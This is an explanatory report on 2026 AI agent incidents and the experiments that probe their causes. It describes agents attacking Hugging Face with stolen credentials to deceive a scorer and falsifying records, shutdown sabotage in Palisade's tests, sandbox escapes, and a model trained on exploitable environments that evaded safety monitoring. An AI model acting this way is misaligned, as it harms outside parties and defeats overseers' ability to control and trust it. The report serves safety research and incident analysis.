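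In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. About 700 agents attacked a company largely to get around a check that did not exist. If OpenAI had told them how it scored the test, they might well have cheated without attacking anyone outside, so the attack would probably not have happened without their false belief about the scorer. That belief does not excuse them, because it was about whether they would get caught, and they knew they did not have permission.

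Stricter scoring may not be enough to remedy reward hacking. These agents expected strict scoring, which led them to more ambitious cheating as they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. A stricter rule might still have denied them the reward.

The investigators' figures on motive are less certain than their account of what happened. Their analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

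| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also thought the two motives were often hard to separate, because a record of another attempt could reveal either a solution or something about the scorer. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to share. The evidence supports the scorer as the leading motive,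 but some agents were probably looking for answers too.

### How reliable the transcripts and their analysis are

Some agents tried to falsify records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the agents manipulated their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which may explain why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read them. If an agent writes down its plan to cheat, it is probably not writing its reasoning to impress a reader.

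The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents knew but weaker evidence of what they would have done in other circumstances, because even candid reasoning may not identify the cause of an action. In Anthropic's reruns, added evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. The agent that cited an impossible task and its peers' behaviour might have continued without either.

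The record also has gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents sometimes communicated in places that the copy of the board did not cover. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at once for reasons the record does not show. The investigators suspected that some outside process had killed them but did not know what it was, so it is unclear whether a safeguard, a fault or something else ended the busiest phase of the attack, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

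The most unusual weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis after taking part in the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

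The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data from a draft figure. The investigators did not catch the agents lying but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Anthropic had a similar problem when Mythos 5's reasoning misled an AI monitor.

A reader sympathetic to the agents would tend to play down their misconduct, so the finding that the agents knew they were out of scope is fairly safe, but the finding that they rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain. Wijk and colleagues also worried that their analysis agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The message counts can be checked against the board, but descriptions of the attackers' sophistication deserve more caution.

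### What the agreed questions left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed in July for investigating an agent's propensities after an incident. These covered topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

Wijk and colleagues estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved existing software, agents often thought of downloading other versions or looking for instructions online, which led them towards the package server.

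This was the only one of the seven questions directly about whether the agents' surroundings had contributed, and it concerned the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues explained in their summary that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Within these limits, the investigators could find plenty of evidence about the model but were unlikely to find that OpenAI's infrastructure or management was chiefly at fault. The report's focus on the agents' behaviour is therefore not evidence that the behaviour mattered more than the engineering.

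The agreement also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, including any effect of the leaky training environment. OpenAI redacted some context on how it had trained and used the model.

Whether the attack fitted a wider pattern was also outside the agreement. The model explanation would be much stronger if the same model had behaved this way on ordinary tasks that it could solve, whereas the test would explain more if the model did so only when a hacking test gave it an impossible task. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had generally tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This suggests a pattern in how the agents communicated, but not necessarily in their willingness to attack outsiders.

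The effect of the missing safeguards is uncertain for the same reason. Wijk and colleagues thought that OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which were off during the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. If they are right, the decision to run without classifiers, though made for good reason, was one of the causes of the attack.

### The dispute over independence

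Critics argued that the investigation was not truly independent because OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and the final text. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also let the investigators quote only thirty passages of original reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. After receiving OpenAI's comments, they made corrections and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They had no legal power to demand records, and any future access would depend on the company's goodwill.

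The investigators conceded that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these concerns had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their substantive claims, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the report. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.

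The record of the three visits supports that last point, because a company intent on hiding the agents' behaviour would probably not have replaced a partial set of transcripts with a nearly complete one. The criticism is stronger when applied to the choice of questions. Pressure to stay on good terms with a company is unlikely to have changed the investigators' count of the agents that joined the attack, but it could have affected which findings they emphasised. The agreement also kept them from examining OpenAI's safeguards and decisions, however frank they were about the rest.

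### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has since examined Anthropic's claims about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines three claims to argue that risk is low: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, and its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

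In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

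If limited capability provides most of the protection against catastrophic harm, more capable models will reduce that protection unless safeguards or alignment training improve. The review addresses why catastrophic harm has not happened, so it does not show what caused the smaller incidents of 2026.

The October review was also restricted. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

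Anthropic has since given METR much better access. In October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no right to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. Readers can thus be less able to check an outside judgement even when closer access has made it better informed.

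METR's involvement has already improved the record of the Claude incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January, while assembling material to share with METR. METR does not appear to have published an investigation of the incidents by early December 2026, so the public explanation of what Claude did still rests mainly on Anthropic's own analysis.

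## Experiments that vary the model, its training or its surroundings

A transcript records what an agent did under one set of conditions. To learn which conditions mattered, investigators have to change them and run the agent again. Anthropic and AISI did this on a small scale when they edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5. Other experiments have made larger changes to an agent's instructions and software, the time it has, its underlying model, or the tasks used to train that model.

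If two experiments differ only in the model or only in the set-up, that difference explains any change in behaviour. Varying only the set-up is not enough, because even if a clearer prompt stops some bad behaviour, a different model might have behaved well under the old prompt.

### The shutdown dispute of 2025

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve a set of simple maths problems, using a command to request each one. After a few problems, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the set. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of Palisade's first 100 runs with it. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs.

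Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the company's interpretability team, proposed that ambiguous instructions, rather than a drive to survive, could explain the resistance to shutdown. The user had asked for answers to the maths problems and also for compliance with a shutdown that would prevent them, without making clear which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

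| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message comes | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

A run counted as compliant only if Gemini's very next action was the request that triggered the shutdown, so a run in which it first looked at a file or tried to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The clarified prompt also fixed a flaw in the test by telling Gemini to keep making requests. Before, it had sometimes made none, believing this was how to accept the shutdown.

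With the same clarified prompts, o3 and the smaller o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs, which makes a failure rate above about 0.6% unlikely. A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later repeated the comparison using Palisade's code. o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's.

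Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that it too attributed the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks. But it disputed that clearer prompts fully solved the problem. Some of the models it tested still sabotaged the shutdown when told that it took precedence over all other instructions. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests, although the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than DeepMind's own prompts.

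Palisade also argued that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so finding one is weak evidence about why the behaviour occurred. The same is true of prompts that produce a behaviour, so it matters how hard the experimenters looked. Palisade said it had found shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried.

When Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, sabotage became more frequent. OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, so the move should have made it clearer which instruction came first. The result therefore fits poorly with the idea that the models were merely unsure about this. A reader who reran Palisade's code nearly eliminated sabotage by describing the exercise as a scored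 task in which a model earned its points by shutting down when warned. That suggests the model acts as if it were being graded, as it always is in training.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised a different objection, that a model might still work out that staying switched on helps it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. The order would then suppress one harmful means to an end without changing the reasoning behind it, which could produce others. One of the researchers replied that the results required only a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists a shutdown because it blocks the task at hand, and were not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter thought the narrow kind was the worrying kind, because a model that reasons further will find that the same means serve many more tasks.

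The argument was almost entirely about instructions, but Palisade had also compared different models under the same instructions. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus faced the same conflict between the task and the shutdown as o3 did, but they never resisted the shutdown, with or without the instruction to allow it. Unclear instructions were therefore not enough to produce sabotage. A model's tendency to keep pursuing the task was not enough either once the instructions were clear, so both were but-for causes of the sabotage.

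Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "misalignment". Google DeepMind defined it as a model pursuing an agenda of its own, and instead classed the behaviour as "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Under a broader definition that also covers using means the developers did not intend, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish some arithmetic is misaligned even if its instructions were muddled.

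### A hundredfold drop with the production set-up

The behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is harder to excuse, because their instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw. But their surroundings differed from those of a customer's agent in ways that might have mattered. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Replacing the short, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models with the harness and system prompt of its products could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100.

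This is the largest effect of a model's surroundings that any developer has reported for the 2026 incidents, and it supports the engineering explanation. The change involved no retraining. OpenAI's product prompts encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and adding such instructions takes almost no effort.

The figure is also the least documented of OpenAI's results. The company called the experiments preliminary and wrote that the rate "can" drop this far, so the figure may be the best case rather than the average. OpenAI attributes the drop to the harness and prompt of ChatGPT in one passage of its report, and to those of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Since the harness and prompt changed together, the result cannot show which of them lowered the rate. OpenAI did not name the model it tested. It was probably not the model that led the attack, because OpenAI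 shut that one down within days of discovering the attack.

OpenAI also didn't report the starting rate, and a hundredfold drop is hard to interpret without it. In July, about 700 of at least 20,000 agents joined the attack. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven. Those seven might never have found one another, and the attack would then have collapsed. But one of them might have been the agent that found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, which was enough to get the others started.

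A standing instruction may also become less effective during a run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the reminder was much less effective after three more turns. Some of the July runs were very long, and OpenAI did not say how long its new test runs lasted.

If the hundredfold figure is correct, the original omission is harder to defend. A filter that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a capability test, but an instruction to attack only the assigned target might not. The instruction's effect is easy to test by running the benchmark with each prompt and comparing how many tasks the model solves in the intended way, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

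### Unsolved tasks and longer runs

The difficulty of the tasks was another part of the agents' surroundings. OpenAI found that the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. To compare the two groups, divide each group's share of the discussed tasks by its size:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

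A never-solved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Because the 93% is rounded, the ratio could be between about 44 and 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, the board covered at most 213 tasks, since 198 is 93% of 213, and at most 15 of those came from the 700 that some model had solved.

Part of this association is almost automatic, because an agent's run ends when it solves its task, while a stuck agent keeps running, explores more of its surroundings and has a reason to look for help. The ratio shows that the great majority of agents on the board were not close to a solution, but it doesn't establish that a hard task made an agent 47 times as likely to attack anybody.

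Some of the 198 tasks that were never solved may be possible but too hard for the models that had tried them, and a stronger model might solve them. OpenAI's records may also list some tasks as solved that are impossible as designed, because a model got the correct answer by an unintended route. The outside investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, which is well above 22%. The two figures count different things, but such unintended solutions would make them compatible.

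Whether a task is impossible or only too hard for current models affects who could have prevented the problem. An impossible task is a defect that its makers can find and remove, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do before they begin. But a benchmark needs some solvable tasks that are beyond current models so that it can measure the next generation. Agents will therefore always meet some tasks they can't solve, and what they do when they get stuck depends on the model and on whether it has a permitted way to stop.

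OpenAI also varied how much reasoning its agents could do, in some cases far beyond what its products allow. Agents with a higher reasoning setting took part in the message board more often. This is better evidence of cause than the figures on difficulty, because OpenAI chose the setting, so an agent's decision to cheat cannot have raised it.

More reasoning could have this effect by making an agent more inclined to break rules, or just by giving it more chances to do so. An agent with a constant 1% chance of looking for a message board in each hour of work has a nearly 10% chance of doing so over ten hours, with no change in its inclination. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a rate per action or per hour, but OpenAI reported participation per agent. Palisade's experiments suggest that longer reasoning does not always make models behave worse. Raising the reasoning setting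 made no noticeable difference to sabotage in most of the models it tested, though it more than doubled the rate in o4-mini.

### Different models in the same situation

For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic made the best comparisons of models in the same surroundings. It ran eight of its released models through each of three simulated scenarios it had built. In the first, a capture-the-flag task had no solution within its stated scope. In the second, the model could not do ordinary programming work without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a package server, an impossible task and a message board where earlier agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack.

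| Model | Severely harmful act in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

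The differences within each column are large, so the model clearly matters, but the models rank differently from column to column. Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the others in capture the flag. In the sandbox scenario, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do so. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A single propensity score for each model would not predict all three results.

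The table also suggests that misbehaviour does not simply grow with capability. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, behaved better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios where the models differed, and better than every older model in the sandbox scenario.

In the scenario with the column of zeros, Anthropic deliberately made the hacking easy so that the result would depend on the models' willingness to attack. The models had an impossible task, a weak package server and a board with directions, and none of them attacked. Those surroundings were therefore not enough to make every strong model do what OpenAI's did. However, the simulation was much simpler than the real event. Each model found notes that others had left, whereas the July agents had hundreds of live peers assigning them work.

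Anthropic also replayed transcripts of its own incidents with other models, starting just before a harmful step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 did not take the next step in about 23% of replays. Most of the older models did not take it in 53 to 67% of replays, and Opus 5 never took it. On the transcript of the internal research model, Opus 5 almost always took the next step.

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 each did worse than the other models on their own transcripts. This is partly because Anthropic chose moments where that model had gone wrong, so other models would probably look better even if they were just as reckless in general. A fair ranking would need to include moments where each of the models had gone wrong. The replays do rule out the strongest form of one engineering explanation, that any model in the same position would have done the same.

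### What changed over a training run

Comparing finished models shows that they differ but not why. To find out why, developers have examined training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and a score determines which of its behaviors become more likely.

OpenAI described training tasks that rewarded the wrong behavior. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and set its update time to a particular moment, but the interface offered no way to set the time. While exploring its environment, the agent found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used these to take control of the machine and change the time, and the task rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

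OpenAI then used a model to search the chains of thought from past training. Agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often during part of one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. Cheating in general also increased over those runs, mostly in mild forms such as looking up answers on public websites.

The rate rose alongside rewarded examples, as one would expect if training taught the habit, but this is only a trend in a single run. A model also becomes more skilled during training, so it may succeed at probing that it would have attempted earlier if it could, and the mix of tasks may have changed. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a second copy on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, which it has not reported doing.

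Unwanted behavior can also become less common during training. Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for the kind of biased reasoning that appeared in the PyPI incident. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in the run and 2.0% late in it. In one group of computer-use tasks, the share of episodes in which the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated fell from about 0.65% to 0.14%. On average, training was reducing the habit in the model that later showed it most severely. Either the mild form seen in training has little to do with the severe one, or the habit remained far too common despite the decline.

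Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 provided a better test. Training for the first included some early "alignment environments", such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these out and also penalised needless clarifying questions. Anthropic worried that the alignment tasks were making the model lazy. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

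In follow-up work, Anthropic compared the released model with a version trained on a broader set of alignment tasks. Both started from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic scored both for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |

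The branches share a starting point and faced the same 12 test scenarios, so this is close to a controlled experiment on training. The released model improved less than half as much as the other branch. If the penalty for asking questions also differed between the branches, that could have affected the results too, because a model that has learned not to ask what is in scope may be more likely to decide for itself.

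### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic went furthest in an experiment published in August 2026. It further trained a model from its large Opus class with reinforcement learning in 80 real training environments, each a task with its own tools and scoring. Anthropic chose only environments where a model had already cheated during a real training run or its reviewers had found a way to cheat. It wanted to see what kind of model a developer would get if it made no effort to exclude such environments.

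The model learned to cheat in those environments and then behaved much worse in others. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked internal systems and outside companies to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic reported in September that the model attacked in 38% of runs of the simplified Hugging Face scenario, in which the company's eight released models never attacked.

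Before the extra training, the same model carried out no unauthorised cyberattacks in the same simulations. This is the most useful comparison because the scenario and the starting model were identical, so something in the extra training produced the change.

The loopholes did not necessarily cause the misbehaviour, because the trained model had also received more reinforcement learning than the version it came from. The ideal control would be a third copy trained for as long in 80 environments without loopholes. Anthropic's released models partly serve as this control, because they have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning and did not misbehave to the same degree. But they also had alignment training, so they differ from the experimental model in more than one way.

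Another problem is that all 80 environments were exploitable. When Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for faults of all kinds, from loopholes to broken tasks, and put those back only after fixing them. In a real training run, therefore, only a minority of tasks are bad. It is unknown how misbehaviour grows as the share of exploitable environments rises from a few per cent to 100%, so it is unclear how far the experiment's results apply to a model that a company would release.

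Despite these gaps, the experiment makes it considerably more plausible that rewards for going out of bounds in training contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's model had earned such rewards, and its agents later attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass a test. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a similar habit, and that model carried out a similar kind of attack. Anthropic added that it did not think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents at Anthropic or at other companies.

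Its researchers also found that the model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader and nothing to gain from cheating. They saw no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. Ordinary alignment tests would therefore have had trouble detecting the model's propensity to cheat, which appeared only in particular surroundings.

### When a flawed task produces a flawed model

These training results blur the line between the two explanations more than any of the incident reports do. A training task with a loophole is a familiar engineering failure, in which someone built the task badly and someone else failed to catch the fault. But the model learns a habit from that task and carries it into every later set-up, including sound ones. Whether an investigator gives a model explanation or an engineering explanation therefore depends on whether they start from the model's bad propensity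 or from the earlier faulty task that caused it.

Here one factor produces the other, unlike a strong model and a leaky sandbox, which can be separate factors that combine. An experiment that holds the model fixed cannot detect the effect of training, because training changes the model. OpenAI's hundredfold result comes from such an experiment. It shows how much the prompt mattered for a model that already had the habit, but not whether a better-trained model would have needed the prompt.

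The organisational failures behind the flawed tasks were ordinary and, apart from their scale, resembled those of a factory that ships defective parts because inspection cannot keep up with production. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. OpenAI blamed unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training.

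Some of what made OpenAI's model dangerous, however, came from training that worked, so it would be premature to attribute the whole matter to engineering failure. OpenAI wanted the model to be persistent and collaborative, and it was. OpenAI also pointed out that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to say during training which shortcuts go too far. When a developer sets out to produce a trait, there may be no faulty task to blame for it.

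Also, nobody could tell from the programming exercise alone that a model that learned to cheat on it would go on to attack an outside company. A reviewer who found the loophole in the library task would expect the model to learn to copy libraries. How far a habit spreads beyond the tasks that taught it depends on how these models learn, so that part of the account belongs to the model explanation.

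Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. By the summer of 2026, a competent reviewer could therefore have known that an exploitable task might do wider damage, even if they couldn't have predicted what form it would take. This weakens the defence that nobody could have foreseen the results of flawed training tasks, especially when Anthropic makes it.

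The repair also depends on which point in the chain one examines. Fixing a training task does not correct a model that has already learned from it. Sealing a sandbox protects the people outside it, but the model will still have the habit when it runs in another sandbox. A developer that finds both faults has to fix both, and may also have to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Simulated tools, locked weights and self-testing

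Nearly all of the experiments with models and training rely on simulation. In Anthropic's test of the model trained to cheat, another language model simulated every tool and server. This keeps outsiders safe, but the simulator's output determines whether an exploit works. Such a test can show what a model will try (its propensity), but it gives almost no evidence of whether the attack would have succeeded against a real system (its capability).

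A simulation may not measure propensity accurately. Whenever one of Anthropic's released models did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag scenario, it had first written, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. A model might behave worse in a simulation because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better because it suspects a test of its character. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Differences between models in the same scenario are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

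The model trained to cheat is a partial exception. In one scenario, it was told that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It still attacked outside infrastructure, even after describing that infrastructure as real. A belief that it was all a game does not explain the attack, unless the model's written reasoning was misleading.

The most direct test would be to run OpenAI's locked-away model in other surroundings, but nobody is now running that model, and no simulation can replace the test. Anthropic's experimental model, used as a substitute, had different training. It shows that rewarding cheating can produce an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not whether this caused the actual attack.

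The shutdown dispute moved faster because outsiders could take part. Palisade, Google DeepMind and a participant in a one-week course project all tested o4-mini, and each could try the others' prompts. They soon agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly about what to call them. Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's hundredfold comparison, because its new evaluation and the prompts it compared are not all public, and nobody outside Anthropic has its 80 training environments.

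That leaves developers to test their own systems, and several of the results suit the company that produced them. OpenAI found that its products are far safer than its test set-up. Anthropic found that its released models would not have attacked Hugging Face, and credited its own work on training environments. Google DeepMind found an innocent explanation for behaviour that its own model also showed. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 was clearly against its own interest. But each company chose which comparison to run, and that choice can decide whether a result supports the model explanation or the engineering one.

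Outsiders can rebuild some training experiments without a developer's private materials. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI's model transparency team, did this for Anthropic's 2025 study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They reported some wider misalignment in models that had learned to cheat outside any company's production training. They also published their code and some of the trained models and their transcripts. Other researchers can vary the tasks in this set-up, including the proportion that a model can exploit, which Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments left fixed.

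## Incident records and how they classify causes

An experiment can compare the same agent with and without a fault in its sandbox. A large collection of incidents could support a similar comparison across many models and companies. If agents caused harm much more often in leaky sandboxes than in sealed ones, regardless of the model, leaks would matter beyond one company's tests.

That comparison requires a count of the tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 recorded incidents involved a leaky sandbox. If 80% of all tests ran in leaky sandboxes, those tests were no more likely than others to end in an incident. If only 8% did, those tests were 46 times as likely as others to end in one. The 100 incident records would look the same in both cases. Most public collections contain only incidents, so they can show that a type of incident recurs and in what circumstances, but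 rarely how much any one factor adds to the risk.

### A framework for coding causes

Records also have to describe causes consistently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation to propose a framework with three kinds of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from the agent's development, including its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or false information. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. The term does not assume that an agent has a humanlike mind. Ezell and colleagues think cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident but arise from system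 and contextual factors.

Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI can serve as a worked example.

| Type of factor | What happened | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| System: learning methods | Anthropic left out training tasks that rewarded accepting failure | Log of training changes |
| System: feedback | Training penalised needless clarifying questions | Log of training changes |
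| Context: tools | The test machine had an internet connection it should not have had | Tool and network records |
| Context: information | The prompt wrongly said that there was no internet access | Prompts |
| Context: task | Nothing limited where the model could look for the flag | Prompts |
| Cognitive: understanding | The model took the date and genuine certificates as signs of a simulation | Reasoning and tool output |
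| Cognitive: decision-making | With more evidence that the internet was real, it acted outside the sandbox about as often | Access to the model for reruns |

In these terms, Anthropic's July account was that false information had led to an error of understanding. Its later account gives more weight to decision-making and training. Both accounts fit the table because the framework generates hypotheses about causes but does not weigh them. The reruns helped to weigh these hypotheses, but they required access to the model.

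Capability and poor supervision are both hard to place in this framework. The framework lists flaws, but OpenAI's agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities because they were skilled. The nearest category is training data that enables misuse. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, but their own list for agents, which they say is not exhaustive, has no entry for a tester who fails to check the network or watch the logs. A database that used only this list would underreport both the growth in skill that a model explanation emphasises and the management failures that an engineering explanation emphasises.

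The categories also overlap. A false statement about internet access is a contextual factor if it comes with the task, but a system factor if it is in the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps because they want to find fixes, and either label can lead to the same fix. But the choice of label changes the totals when someone counts incidents by cause.

### Records that investigators need

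Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete, timestamped logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including prompts, reasoning, actions and material from outside sources. They also recommend that developers document the system, any changes to it, and details of each tool, including how the agent got access to it and what state it was in before and after. A published report could contain redacted logs, with the full versions available to investigators on request.

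In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model would fail to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognise them and comply anyway. The same uncertainty, about whether an error was one of understanding or decision-making, was central to the argument about Claude.

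Logs must also be kept long enough for someone to examine them. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its policies. OpenAI discovered some of its June 2026 incidents only in August or September. If similar incidents occurred among customers whose logs were kept for only 30 days, the evidence could have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

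### What the main collections count

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations and included only those that seemed most interesting. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 44 cases, which may have more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave.

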